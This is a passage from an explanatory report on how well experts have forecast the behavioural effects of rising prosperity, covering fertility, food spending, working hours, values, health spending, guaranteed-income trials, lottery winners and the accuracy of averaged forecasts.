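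IIASA's researchers have not settled whether fertility will recover. Marois and Lutz reject the idea that development will raise it again, and argue that societies can prosper without a rebound if they invest in education and productivity. But IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) describes projections to 2300 by their colleague Samir KC, whose central scenario has every country converging on 1.75 births per woman. For China, now at about 1.0, that would be a much larger rebound than the UN expects for countries past their population peak. Even then, the world's population would fall to about 4.2 billion by 2300. *Long-term population projections* (2024) calculates that if fertility never recovers towards replacement, about four fifths of all human births have already happened.

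On present evidence, the fertility rebound that the UN projects looks too optimistic. Fertility has often risen from very low levels, but the rises have seldom lasted. Ciganda and colleagues think even the smaller recovery in their own forecasts is more likely to be too high than too low.

### What the forecasts assume about income and technology

Rising income explains little of the recent decline in fertility. Fernández-Villaverde points out that births are falling in rich and poor countries, and in booming and stagnating economies. By his figures, Colombia has 1.06 births per woman, Iran 1.44 and Turkey 1.48, all below the much richer United States at about 1.6. The Chinese outlet Red Star News (红星新闻, 2026) reports that his research with Norrick also found falling fertility among poorer and less educated people, whose larger families had helped keep the average up.

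Income still matters over the longer run. Kishenin and colleagues argue that higher living standards helped lower fertility by giving people more education, better careers and more control over whether to have children. They also cite evidence that in rich countries, births fall further when living standards or women's employment decline. Growing richer may therefore help reduce family size to about two children without determining how much further fertility falls.

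This makes it hard to forecast family size under radical abundance by comparing rich countries with poor ones. The pattern of 2005 implied that the richest societies would have more children, but the pattern of 2023 implies fewer. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick suggest that the richest countries may eventually have the world's highest fertility, though still below replacement level. That could happen without any rebound in rich countries if fertility in poorer ones fell further.

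Neither the UN's method nor IHME's can directly estimate how many children people would have if, for example, their incomes rose tenfold. The UN's model projects fertility from past fertility alone. IHME's model uses four drivers, none of which is income, and assumes that they will keep affecting births as they have in the past.

The UN also assumes that the conditions behind the decline will persist. It warns that its projections may be too high if education and family planning spread faster than before, and too low if people again want early marriage and large families. It doesn't model technologies that might change the cost of raising children or the ages at which people can have them. If household robots took over most of the care of small children, the UN's forecasts would not change until birth rates changed.

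## Which predictions about the effects of prosperity came true?

Some predictions of what people do as they grow richer have held up for decades, and one has held up for more than 160 years. Forecasters were famously less successful with working hours and family size. They usually misjudged how much people's behaviour would change, and sometimes misjudged the direction.

### Food

In 1857 Ernst Engel, who directed the statistical bureau of Saxony, claimed that poorer families spend a larger share of their budgets on food. He relied on the budgets of 199 working-class families in Belgium (Chai and Moneta, 2010). Families on poor relief spent 71% of their budgets on food, while "comfortable" families, with about twice the income, spent 62%. Engel called the pattern a law and applied it to Saxony.

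People can eat only so much, so a family that grows richer spends more on food but spends most of the extra money on other things. Engel used this to answer Malthus, arguing that if demand for food grows more slowly than income, a growing economy can use more of its resources to produce other goods, and a larger population need not be poorer.

Later researchers tested Engel's law many times. *Engel's Law Around the World 150 Years Later* (Anker, 2011) reports that Carle Zimmerman thought in 1932 that the law applied to no more than half of the world's people. In 1957 Hendrik Houthakker found that about 40 surveys from some 30 countries all confirmed it. The pattern was real, although Engel had probably tidied his figures to make it look more regular.

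American households spent 42.5% of their budgets on food in 1901 and 13.1% in 2002–03, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Spending on food*. Richer households today also spend a smaller share of their income on food than poorer ones. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Food Prices and Spending* (2026) reports that in 2024 the poorest fifth of American households spent 33.0% of their pre-tax income on food and the richest fifth 6.4%.

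But the decline has nearly stopped. Food still made up 13.0% of household spending in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures* (2026). One reason is that Americans increasingly pay other people to cook. Between 1997 and 2025, the share of disposable income they spent on food at home fell from 6.1% to 4.8%, while the share they spent on eating out rose from 4.3% to 4.9%.

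Engel predicted only the direction of the change, and his data would have been a poor guide to its size. In the Belgian budgets, a 1% rise in income went with a rise of about 0.86% in food spending. At that rate, a tenfold rise in income would have cut the 1901 American food share only to about 31%. Anker cites more recent estimates of about 0.7% in poor countries and 0.1% to 0.3% in rich ones. Food also became cheaper relative to other goods, and families became smaller.

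### Jobs in services

The economists Allan Fisher (1935) and Colin Clark (1940) observed that workers move from farms to factories, and then to services, as countries grow richer. Fuchs notes in *Economic Growth and the Rise of Service Employment* that they did not derive this from economic theory.

The French economist Jean Fourastié offered an explanation in *Le Grand Espoir du XXe siècle* (1949), published when roughly a third of French workers still farmed. According to *Technical Progress and Structural Change in Jean Fourastie's Theory of Development* (Alcouffe and le Bris, 2020), he started from the observations that productivity rises faster in manufacturing than in services and that people eventually have enough food and manufactured goods.

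Suppose a town has 50 factory workers and 50 people in services such as teaching and nursing. Output per factory worker doubles, while output per service worker stays the same. If the townspeople want only 20% more manufactured goods, the factories need 30 workers, and the other 20 can move into services. The economist William Baumol later described a further consequence, known as cost disease. Schools and hospitals have to raise pay to compete with the factories for staff, so their services become more expensive even though their workers are no more productive.

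The sociologist Daniel Bell made the shift to service work central to *The Coming of Post-Industrial Society* (1973). Most American workers already had service jobs by then, so this part of his forecast mainly extended a trend. His bolder prediction, that scientists and other professionals would become the leading group in society, is much harder to judge.

*Fourastié's foresight after 50 years* (Hospers, 2003) concluded that the service society Fourastié described had largely arrived. About four in five workers in the United States and France now have service jobs. *Prédire à la fois les Trente Glorieuses et une stagnation économique* (Le Bris and Gray, 2023) also credits him with foreseeing France's post-war boom and a period of stagnation from around 2000. He deserves less credit for the date of the stagnation, since growth in western Europe had already slowed sharply in the 1970s.

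### Fourastié's 40,000 hours

Fourastié was much less accurate about how long people would work. In the 1960s he envisaged a man's working life shrinking to 40,000 hours. Worms (1979), in *La réduction de la durée hebdomadaire du travail*, quotes his figures: a career of 33 years instead of 50, 12 weeks of annual leave instead of four, and a 30-hour week instead of 48. That comes to 1,200 hours a year and 39,600 over a lifetime.

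Average working hours in France did fall, from about 3,000 a year in 1880 to 1,600 around 2000, according to a talk given at that time and published by Semaines sociales de France (2024). But even someone who worked 1,600 hours a year for only 33 years would work 52,800 hours in total.

Ausubel and Grubler calculated in *Working Less and Living Longer* that lifetime working hours in Britain fell from 124,000 in 1856 to 69,000 in 1981. At the same yearly percentage rate, they would reach Fourastié's forecast of 40,000 in the 2090s. The passage Worms quotes gives no date, so the forecast could still come true, but Fourastié's generation did not live to see it, and their grandchildren probably won't either.

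Fourastié thought people who had met their basic needs would give up some of their standard of living for a better way of life. In a text reproduced in Fourastié-Sauvy's *Jean Fourastié*, he estimated that by working less since 1900, people had already given up about half of the living standard they could have had.

Both of his forecasts assumed that people would eventually have enough food and manufactured goods. That assumption was nearly enough to predict the shift to services. To forecast working hours, he also had to judge whether people would then buy more services or take more time off. They bought more services than he expected, which supported the shift he had predicted but also helped keep working hours longer than he had predicted.

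### What people say they value

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart tried to forecast how prosperity would change people's priorities. In 1971 he reported that younger people in six western European countries put less weight than their elders on economic security and order, and more on political freedom. He later called these two sets of priorities materialist and postmaterialist.

Inglehart thought that people value most what was scarce when they were young, and that they largely keep those priorities for life. Inglehart (2007) attributes the change in values to the economic growth and welfare states of the post-war years, when many Europeans grew up without fearing for their survival. On this theory, a society's values change slowly as these generations replace older ones.

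To measure priorities, he asked people to choose the two most important of four national goals. He classified those who chose keeping order and fighting rising prices as materialists, those who chose free speech and giving people more say in government as postmaterialists, and everyone else as mixed.

Inglehart correctly predicted that postmaterialists would become more common relative to materialists. In the countries he first studied, materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by about four to one in the early 1970s, and the two groups were roughly equal by 2000. The change was slower than he expected, as Russell Dalton had warned in 1977. By 2006 the four youngest generations in the surveys hardly differed from one another, so replacing older people with younger ones will eventually stop changing the average.

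It is less clear that childhood security caused the change. Duch and Taylor (1993) analysed surveys conducted in eight western European countries between 1973 and 1984. They found that economic conditions early in people's lives did not affect their answers, while education and conditions at the time of the survey mattered much more.

Evidence from Japan also suggests that adults can change their priorities quickly. Scott Flanagan reported that the share of Japanese materialists fell from 38% in 1976 to 14% in 1980. Younger people replace well under a tenth of a country's adults in four years, so most of that fall must have come from people changing their answers. Older people's attitudes to authority also changed. Nobutaka Ike found that the share of Japanese people born around 1900 who were willing to leave everything to political leaders fell from 52% in 1953 to 39% in 1968.

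Inglehart's questions may explain some of these swings. When inflation is low, fewer people choose "fighting rising prices" as a goal. Employment isn't among the four goals, so someone worried about losing their job can't show it and may be classed as a postmaterialist. *Postmaterialism in world societies* (1999) cites earlier work that found essentially random patterns in Americans' answers. In *Measuring Postmaterialism* (1999), Inglehart and Abramson replied that the answers strongly predict people's views on other issues, and they defended the generational explanation.

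Political parties have not followed the trend Inglehart described. LSE's *Testing Ronald Inglehart's value change theory* (2021) reports that almost all western European parties gave more space in their manifestos to materialist issues than to postmaterialist ones between 1990 and 2019, and that the gap widened. Manifestos are only indirect evidence of what voters value, because parties also write them in response to events and rivals.

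Inglehart was right that postmaterialist values would spread in western Europe, at least until about 2000, but he probably overstated the influence of childhood. The shift doesn't show that richer people want fewer goods, because someone can rank free speech above stable prices and still want a bigger house. Consumption kept rising as postmaterialists became more common.

### Health

In *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007), Hall and Jones calculated that Americans should probably devote more than 30% of their spending to health by 2050, about twice the share in 2000. They argued that people soon tire of extra consumption but not of extra years. Someone with two cars gains little from a third, but another year of life gives her more time to enjoy everything she owns.

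In the simplest version of their model, people get the most from their income when

health spending / other spending = η<sub>h</sub> / η<sub>c</sub>

Here η<sub>h</sub> is the percentage by which 1% more health spending lengthens life, and η<sub>c</sub> is the percentage by which 1% more consumption improves each year of life. If η<sub>h</sub> is 0.1 and η<sub>c</sub> is 0.6, people should spend a sixth as much on health as on everything else, or 14% of the total. If they grow richer and η<sub>c</sub> falls to 0.3, health's share should rise to 25%. But if medicine also becomes half as effective at the margin, so that η<sub>h</sub> falls to 0.05, the share should stay at 14%.

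The projection therefore depends on how quickly people lose interest in extra consumption, which is σ in the model of working hours. Hall and Jones set σ at 2 in their main case. That is close to the 2.1 implied by Keynes's forecast of a 15-hour week, but the actual hours of British men implied only about 1.4. A lower σ makes health's share rise more slowly. Across all the assumptions Hall and Jones tried, the best share for health in 2050 ranged from 23% to 45%.

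Health spending has risen since they wrote, but unevenly. US health spending grew from 5% of GDP in 1960 to over 17% around 2010, then seemed to level off (Conversable Economist, *US Health Care Expenditures*, 2025). The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services now expects it to rise again, from 18.4% of GDP in 2025 to 20.6% in 2034 (CRFB, *National Health Expenditures Continue to Rise*).

This would be an increase of about 0.24 percentage points a year. Hall and Jones's 30% is a share of consumption and government purchases, which leaves out private investment, so it is equivalent to roughly 26% of GDP. Reaching that by 2050 would take an increase of about 0.3 points a year, while reaching 30% of GDP would take nearly twice the projected increase. Health spending could still reach their figure, but at the projected pace it would fall slightly short.

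The projection is also difficult to score because Hall and Jones calculated what Americans ought to spend. If actual spending falls short, they could conclude that Americans are spending too little. But researchers can check some of their claims about behaviour. One is that the value people place on staying alive should rise faster than their income, and they cite two studies that found it had risen about twice as fast.

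Other evidence counts against them. Within the United States, people with higher incomes spend a smaller share of their income on health. Hall and Jones suggest this is because insurance limits people's choices. But health's share of GDP has also risen in every OECD country with data, according to NBER (2013), so American insurance alone can't explain the rise.

### Why some forecasts did better

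The most successful of these forecasts were about whether a share of spending or employment would rise or fall over several decades. The failed ones were about an amount, such as weekly hours or total population, or a turning point, such as the baby boom. This suggests that experts can foresee the direction of slow shifts in how people divide their money and work, but not their size or speed. This is only a hypothesis, since it rests on a few forecasts that are well known partly because they came true.

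Some forecasts look more successful than others partly because they claimed less. Keynes and Notestein were right that working hours and births, respectively, would fall, and both would look successful if they had predicted only the direction. Engel would look like a failure if he had used his Belgian figures to predict how much Americans would spend on food in 2000.

Forecast accuracy probably also depends on whether the causes of a change push in the same direction. Higher incomes and cheaper food both reduce the share of spending that goes on food. Rising factory productivity and satisfied demand for goods both move workers into services. But with working hours and family size, the income and substitution effects oppose each other, so a forecaster has to judge which is stronger. Hall and Jones faced a similar problem with health, which is one reason their range is so wide.

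A share can be as hard to forecast as a total. AJMC's *By 2026, National Health Spending Will Climb to 19.7% of Economy* reported that CMS expected health spending to reach 19.7% of GDP and $5.7 trillion in 2026. The agency's latest estimates for that year are 18.7% and $6.0 trillion, so it missed both the share and the total by about 5%. Assuming the share would stay at its 2016 level of 17.9% would have been slightly more accurate than the agency's forecast.

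The successful predictions also overlap. Shares of spending add up to 100%, so when food's share falls, the share spent on other things must rise. Much of that rise has been in services, including health care. Engel, Fourastié, and Hall and Jones were therefore partly describing the same change, and their forecasts are weaker evidence of foresight than three unrelated successes would be.

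## Do experts correctly predict what people do with unearned money?

Old forecasts about prosperity are hard to score because so much besides income changed in the decades they covered. Experiments that give people money offer a cleaner test. Researchers can pick recipients at random, compare them with similar people who receive very little, and collect experts' forecasts before anyone knows the results. Unconditional payments also isolate the effect of having more income.

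### A thousand dollars a month

OpenResearch, a non-profit, led one of the largest and most careful of these experiments in parts of Texas and Illinois from November 2020 to October 2023. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI helped fund it after arguing that the country might need a basic income if new technology displaced many workers.

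The 3,000 participants were aged 21 to 40, with household incomes of up to three times the official poverty line. A randomly chosen 1,000 of them received an unconditional, tax-free $1,000 a month for three years, and the other 2,000 received $50 a month. Average household income before the trial was about $29,900, so the larger payment raised it by about 40%.

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024; revised January 2026) estimates that the payments lowered the share of recipients with a job by 4.1 percentage points, compared with 63% employment in the $50 group. Recipients worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week, from an average of 30 that counts people without jobs as working zero hours. Diaries that participants kept on a phone app showed a similar drop of 1.4 hours. Partners cut their hours by about as much as the recipients did. For every dollar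 of payment, the household's other income fell by about 28 cents.

Most of the fall in hours came from people not having a job, rather than from workers shortening their week. Low-paid jobs may not let workers choose a shorter week. Before the larger payments began, 44% of employed participants said they would prefer to work more or fewer hours.

The estimated fall in employment is 2.3 points based on participants' own answers and 6.6 points based on employers' reports to state unemployment insurance agencies. Those reports miss some contract and gig work. The 4.1 figure combines the two sources. The original abstract from July 2024 gave a fall of 2.0 points, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The employment effects of a guaranteed income* (2024).

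Recipients used most of the extra time for leisure. The researchers could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise or self-improvement. Recipients became more interested in starting a business but were hardly more likely to start one. College enrolment did not clearly rise, though younger recipients may have studied slightly more.

In the first year, recipients also felt better about their lives and had less stress and better mental health, but by the second year these gains had faded and were no longer statistically clear. A one-year trial would have suggested that the money made people happier.

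The payments had no clear effect on family life. Vivalt and colleagues found no significant change in marriage or divorce. *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children* (Krause, Rhodes and colleagues, 2025) found no change in births or in how much participants wanted a pregnancy, and ruled out a rise in childbearing of more than about 15%. Recipients were slightly more likely to report a positive pregnancy test, but the researchers tested so many outcomes that this could easily be due to chance.

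### What the economists expected

Bartik, Broockman and colleagues (2023, *The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers*) asked other economists to predict their results before releasing them. They emailed 795 affiliates of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a large American network of academic economists, and 43 answered the questions about employment. They also posted a public survey on a website where researchers forecast the results of unpublished studies. The survey stayed open until March 2024, with payments based on accuracy, and just over 90 people answered most of its questions.

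The table compares the NBER economists' median forecasts with the results. Vivalt and colleagues asked about effects near the end of the trial, so the results differ from the averages for the whole period. The last column shows whether the economists did better than someone predicting no effect.

| Effect of the payments | Median forecast | Result | Which was closer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with a job | −0.5 points | −2.9 points | Economists |
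| Hours worked per week | −0.9 | −1.7 | Economists |
| Yearly wage and salary income | −$700 | −$2,700 | Economists |
| Time without a job | +3.7 weeks | +3.5 weeks | Economists |
| Hourly wage | +$1.00 | −$0.20 | "No effect" |
| Share looking for work | −2.8 points | +7.0 points | "No effect" |
| Share enrolled in higher education | +2.9 points | +0.2 points | "No effect" |

As a group, the economists correctly predicted that people would work less, and they were almost exactly right about how much longer people would go without a job. But they predicted only about half of the fall in hours and a sixth of the fall in employment. Vivalt and colleagues call the forecasts of labour supply fairly accurate because most fell within the results' margins of error. This is a lenient standard, since the margins are wide. The employment forecast would have fallen outside the margin if the researchers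 had scored it against employers' records, either alone or combined with the survey.

The economists did worse at predicting what people would do while out of work. They expected hourly wages to rise, presumably because recipients could afford to wait for a better job. Recipients did wait longer, but the researchers asked about 35 aspects of job quality, including pay, training and treatment by managers, and found no overall improvement.

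The economists' least accurate forecast was about job search. They expected fewer recipients to look for work, but many more did. Vivalt and colleagues suggest that forecasters overlooked that people who have left a job often want another, and that the payments were about to end. However, recipients applied for about 0.8 fewer jobs over three months than the comparison group, which averaged 5.5.

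Forecasters also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. Vivalt and colleagues warn that any one economist was likely to be far off, even on questions about labour supply where the group did well. In the public survey, the median forecast was a 0.6-point fall in employment, but the mean was a 0.3-point rise, so some forecasters must have expected the money to raise employment a lot.

The public survey also asked how recipients would spend their time. On average, forecasters expected them to work 1.2 hours a week less, but to spend 8.5 more hours on leisure, 1.8 more on cooking, cleaning and other unpaid work, and 0.6 more on sleep. Those increases exceed the time saved on work by almost ten hours a week. Recipients actually gained about 1.3 hours of leisure and slept slightly less. Most forecasters probably didn't check that the hours added up, though each guess may have seemed reasonable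 on its own.

These forecasts are better evidence than a famous prediction that someone remembered afterwards. But only about one in twenty of the economists who received the email answered the employment questions, and those who did may have known more than their colleagues or cared more about the subject. The seven results also come from the same people in the same trial, so judging economists' accuracy in general would take many studies.

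Campaigners had made bolder predictions about guaranteed income, but few had written them down precisely enough to score. Landry (2024), in *Guaranteed Income In The Wild*, reviewed the most rigorous American trials for the Jain Family Institute, which supports such payments. The review found little sign of the valuable new businesses or returns to education that supporters had hoped for. Recipients also did not spend the money on alcohol, drugs or gambling, as critics had feared they would.

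Landry concluded that the trials were consistent with no appreciable effect on work. The revised OpenResearch figures and a later review make this harder to accept. Corinth and Mayhew, of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, found 30 randomised trials that reported effects on employment. On average, employment rose by 0.8 percentage points, but in the four largest trials it fell by an average of 3.2. Half of the 30 trials had at most 151 recipients, and researchers lost track of an average of 37% of participants per trial. The four largest trials deserve more weight, but they include OpenResearch's, so their average doesn't independently confirm its result.

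### Earlier experiments

The US government tested a similar idea between 1968 and 1980, in four experiments with a negative income tax, which guarantees a family a minimum income and withdraws part of the payment as the family earns more. Suppose a family is guaranteed $10,000 and loses 50 cents of it for each dollar earned. The extra income discourages work, and so does keeping only half of each extra dollar in wages. We would therefore expect people to cut their hours more than if the payments didn't shrink as they earned more.

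The OpenResearch trial's analysis plan, *The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers*, summarises the experiments' results. Men cut their yearly hours by 5% to 8%, single mothers by 7% to 13%, and married mothers by 17% to 21%. The experiments had serious flaws, including errors in the random selection and families who dropped out or misreported their income. Misreporting matters especially because hiding earnings would have increased a family's payment and made the family appear to work less.

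The OpenResearch recipients cut their hours by about 4%, slightly less than the men in the 1970s experiments did. Vivalt and colleagues found no clear difference between men and women. A forecaster relying on the older experiments would have expected one, but only 22% of the OpenResearch participants were married, so the trial provides little evidence about wives.

Keynes's theory would have predicted a much larger response. His forecast of a 15-hour week after an eightfold rise in income implies that a 40% rise would cut hours by about 17%. The payments were relatively smaller by the later surveys, because incomes in the comparison group had grown, but the implied cut would still be about 11%. His theory implies an even larger cut for these payments because they did not raise wages.

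### Lottery winners at work

Lotteries provide much larger sums and pick winners at random among people with the same number of tickets. In 2001, Guido Imbens, Donald Rubin and Bruce Sacerdote reported on a survey of Massachusetts winners. People who had won up to $100,000 cut their earnings by about 11% of the extra income from the prize, and those aged 55 to 65 cut theirs by more.

In 2017, David Cesarini and co-authors estimated that Swedish lottery winners' annual earnings fell by about 1.1% of their prize, mainly because they worked fewer hours. In a 2024 paper, Mikhail Golosov and co-authors estimated that American winners earned 43 cents less for each extra dollar they could spend.

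The Swedish and American figures look very different, mostly because they use different denominators. A Swede who wins $100,000 earns about $1,100 less a year. Economists usually assume that winners spread a prize over the rest of their lives, which for most winners means spending 4% to 5% of it in the first year. If the Swede spends $4,000 that year, earnings fall by about 27 cents for each dollar spent. The American figure is still higher, but less than twice as high.

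The same assumption fails badly for the OpenResearch trial. Vivalt and colleagues calculate that an average participant, aged 30, should have saved about 90% of the money for later life and spent about $95 more a month. But recipients saved almost none of it, and their recorded spending rose by $284 a month. The true increase was probably larger, because people forget purchases when they answer surveys. If the researchers had assumed that recipients saved like lottery winners, they would have concluded that each dollar of extra spending reduced earnings by $2.61.

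People may treat a monthly payment as income and a lump sum as wealth. The OpenResearch participants were also younger and poorer than most lottery winners, so they had more urgent uses for the money. A forecaster would need to know how the money arrives as well as how much people get.

### Marriage and children

Winning a lottery seems to encourage births, as Becker's theory of family size implies, though the effects are small and depend on who wins.

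*Fortunate Families* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2026) followed Swedish lottery winners for up to ten years. It compared people who had the same chance of winning, such as subscribers with the same number of tickets in the same draw. For each million kronor won (about $140,000), unmarried men became 4.7 percentage points more likely to marry within five years (a 30% increase), and male winners had 0.056 more children over ten years (a 14% increase).

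Women who won had no clear increase in marriages or births. Their risk of divorce within two years nearly doubled, but the difference had disappeared by ten years, so the money may have ended failing marriages sooner. The gap in births between male and female winners was widest among those over 35, an age at which fewer women can still have children.

Lottery wins had a similar effect on fertility in Taiwan as in Sweden, even though Taiwan's fertility is much lower. *The Effect of Financial Resources on Fertility* (Tsai, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared 1,218 households that had won more than NT$1 million (about $33,000) with over half a million that had won small prizes. By the sixth year after the win, the big winners had on average 0.066 more children than they would otherwise have had. The comparison households had 0.32 children on average over the same period. Most of the effect came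 from prizes above NT$10 million, roughly the cost of raising a child.

In a revised version, Tsai, Han and colleagues (2025) estimate that winning NT$5 million (about $165,000) adds 0.06 children. Childless people account for most of the increase. As Becker would have expected, winners who were already parents tended to spend on the children they had, for example on homes near better schools or education overseas.

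American lottery winners responded differently. *The Effect of Financial Resources on Homeownership, Marriage, and Fertility* (Bulman, Goodman and Isen, 2022) found that single men and women became more likely to marry after a win. They had children slightly sooner, but hardly any more in total. Cesarini and colleagues combined their own results with other large lottery studies and concluded that unearned wealth increases births. A forecaster still could not assume that it would do so everywhere.

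The OpenResearch trial found no clear effect on births, which is consistent with these findings. Recipients got $34,200 more than the comparison group over three years. If births rose in proportion to the money, as they did among Swedish men, that sum would add about 0.014 children per recipient. Krause and colleagues used birth records to rule out an increase of more than 0.02, so they could have missed an effect of the Swedish size. In Chelsea, Massachusetts, researchers found that payments of up to $400 a month for nine months increased pregnancy rates.

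Even precise lottery results would leave a wide range of forecasts for a much richer society. The 2022 version of the Taiwanese study implies that a 1% rise in wealth increases births by 0.04% to 0.05%, and the 2025 version implies 0.15%. If wealth rose tenfold in a country where women have one child on average, the earlier estimate would raise the average to about 1.1 children and the later one to about 1.4, both well below replacement level.

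### What people say they would do

In 1955 Nancy Morse and Robert Weiss reported that 80% of employed American men said they would keep working even if they inherited enough to live comfortably. Lottery winners seem to behave much as those men predicted. Richard Arvey and two colleagues surveyed 117 winners for a 2004 study, and about 85% had continued to work.

The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the groups lived half a century apart and many prizes were too small to live on. The question also leaves out the most common response, which is to work fewer hours. Someone who moves from five days a week to four is still working, but if everyone did this, the working week would shrink by a fifth. Even if people are right that they wouldn't quit, their answers give a forecaster little idea of how many hours they would work.

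The OpenResearch trial suggests that people's intentions predict some choices better than others. Recipients were no more eager for a pregnancy than the comparison group, and they had no more children. They said they were more likely to start a business within five years, but few had done so by the end of the trial. Starting a business takes time, so some may still start one.

Recipients worked less, but there is some evidence that they came to see work as more important for individuals and for society, according to *New Research*, a page of abstracts by Sarah Miller, one of the trial's researchers. A forecaster who had surveyed only their attitudes might have predicted that they would work more.

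### From a few people to everyone

Someone who leaves a job because of a three-year payment will need another when the payments end, and may have to explain a gap in her employment history. So even a person who would like to stop working for good has a reason to keep working. The OpenResearch recipients seem to have planned ahead for this. The payments' effect on employment grew over roughly the first two years, but appears to have shrunk as the end approached and recipients did more to find work. A permanent payment of the same size might reduce work by more.

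Permanence could also make the money more useful. Landry notes that most of the studies in which family income clearly helped children involved payments that parents could expect to last for many years. A worker might train for a new career if she knew the money would continue, but not if it would stop halfway through the course.

A payment to everyone would affect wages and prices too. When a few hundred people in a city work less, employers can easily replace them. If millions did, Landry argues, employers would probably have to raise wages, which would draw some people back to work. A government would also have to fund the payments, and higher taxes would change behaviour in ways a donor-funded trial cannot measure.

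Alaska's yearly dividend, paid to every resident, is the closest thing in the United States to a permanent, universal payment. It was $1,606 in 2019, far too little to live on. Economists disagree about its effect on work. The OpenResearch analysis plan describes one study that found people worked fewer hours and another that found no change in employment but more part-time work. The second study's data did not show whether full-time workers had cut their hours or people without jobs had taken part-time ones. Residents also spend their dividends in local shops, which may create jobs and partly hide any drop in work caused by the extra income.

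In 2011 Iran began paying more than 70 million people 28% of the median per-capita household income. Researchers found no fall in the share of people working or looking for work, though people under 30 may have worked slightly less. But the government was cutting fuel and bread subsidies at the same time, so households did not gain the full amount.

None of these payments made people rich. OpenResearch recipients who got $1,000 a month still needed wages to cover the rent, so the trial cannot show what they would do if most of what they wanted cost almost nothing. The response may also grow as people become better off. Recipients who started above the poverty line cut their earnings more than poorer ones, and Golosov and co-authors found the same pattern among lottery winners. Extrapolating linearly from the average response could therefore underestimate how much less people would work.

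How much time people take off work also depends on what others do. A lottery winner who takes Wednesdays off will find most of her friends at work, but if everyone had the day free, she might enjoy it more and want another. Concern for status could have the opposite effect, because a payment to everyone puts nobody ahead of their neighbours.

Winning the lottery may have helped Swedish men marry partly by making them better off than other men. The increase in marriages was concentrated among men with below-average incomes, and Cesarini and colleagues estimate that marriage accounts for 20% to 40% of the extra births among male winners. If relative wealth mattered, giving the money to every man would produce fewer extra marriages and births than the lottery results suggest.

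## Do specialists forecast social behaviour better than other people or simple rules?

The OpenResearch cash trial is only one test of economists' forecasts, but researchers have compared tens of thousands of other forecasts with actual results. In most of these comparisons, specialists were somewhat more accurate than untrained people but often no better than a simple rule. Averaging several people's forecasts seems to improve accuracy more than choosing a better-qualified forecaster.

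### Forecasting experiments

The largest collection of forecasts comes from the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers describe their studies and invite people to predict the results. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed all 100 projects posted there between 2020 and 2024. More than 4,700 people had made 53,298 forecasts, and 66 of the projects had results. The average forecast predicted treatment effects well, but forecasters tended to overestimate their size.

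Forecasts like these can contain information and still be no more accurate than assuming that nothing will happen. Suppose three training programmes raise employment by 1, 2 and 3 percentage points, and an economist predicts 2, 4 and 6. She has ranked the programmes correctly, but her errors are 1, 2 and 3 points, the same as if she had predicted zero each time. Halving her forecasts would make them all correct. In the revised version of their paper, DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend this kind of correction, known as shrinkage, and giving more weight to people whose earlier forecasts were accurate.

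*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) compared predictions by 640 behavioural scientists in five studies with simple models and rules such as "no effect". The scientists were never consistently better and were often worse, partly because they overestimated how well behavioural interventions work and how often published psychology findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the experiments.

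Shrinkage would have made the OpenResearch forecasts worse, however, because those economists had already underestimated how much people would reduce their work. The projects on the Social Science Prediction Platform include teacher training in El Salvador and psychological support for mothers in Nigeria. Forecasters may overestimate the effects of such programmes without overestimating how much people respond to money. A correction based on the platform's average error could therefore push a forecast about abundance in the wrong direction.

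Academics forecast better than non-academics, but expertise in a study's own field made no difference. People who felt more confident were less accurate, which Vivalt (2025) attributes to particular overconfident forecasters. A panel of motivated regular forecasters did better than other users of the forecasting site, but returning users in general did not.

Academics also have trouble with a simpler task, choosing the more effective of two policies. Otis, in *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*, collected 9,295 forecasts from 863 academics about seven large experiments in Jordan, Kenya, Sweden and the United States. Only 65% of individual academics picked the better policy, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

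### What averaging can and cannot do

*Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2017) reports an experiment that shows how much better a group can forecast than its individual members. The researchers paid 9,861 online workers to press the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes, with a point for each pair. Each worker saw one of 18 versions of the instructions, which offered different rates of pay or other kinds of motivation, such as a donation to charity or a comparison with other people's scores. The researchers then showed 208 academics the average scores for three of the versions and asked them to predict the other 15.

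The average of the academics' forecasts had a correlation of 0.77 with the results, and its typical error was 93 points, about 5% of the average score. A typical academic's own forecast was off by 169 points, and 96% of academics did worse than the average forecast. Averaging just five academics' forecasts gave most of the benefit, reducing the error to 114 points, and averaging 20 reduced it to 99.

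Suppose people will work 30 hours a week in 2060, and five economists forecast 21, 26, 33, 35 and 40 hours. Their errors average 6.2 hours. But their average forecast is 31 hours, which is only one hour out, because the low forecasts offset the high ones.

Now suppose all five also assume that parliament will pass a law cutting the week by ten hours, and it never does. Their forecasts become 11, 16, 23, 25 and 30 hours. The average forecast is 21, nine hours too low, and the economists' individual errors also average nine hours. Nobody's forecast is too high, so nothing offsets the low ones.

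If individual errors are independent of one another, the expected squared error of an average of N forecasts is

b² + s²/N

Here b is the error that everyone shares, and s is the standard deviation of the individual errors. If b is 5 hours and s is 10, a single forecast will typically be off by about 11 hours. Averaging 25 forecasts reduces this to 5.4 hours, but averaging even a million would leave an error of 5 hours.

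Averaging the forecasts of all 208 academics instead of 20 similarly reduced the error only from 99 points to 93, so most of the remaining error was probably shared. Their average forecast was off by more than 200 points for only one version of the task, which offered very low pay. DellaVigna and Pope suggest that the academics may have misread earlier research or the setting in the same way, or that the experiment may have produced an unusual result.

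Many famous forecasts about prosperity failed because forecasters made the same errors. For example, all seven of the Census Bureau's 1945 and 1946 projections of the 1970 population were too low, so no average of them could have been right. Adding forecasts from more demographers who also failed to foresee the baby boom would not have helped.

### Who predicted best?

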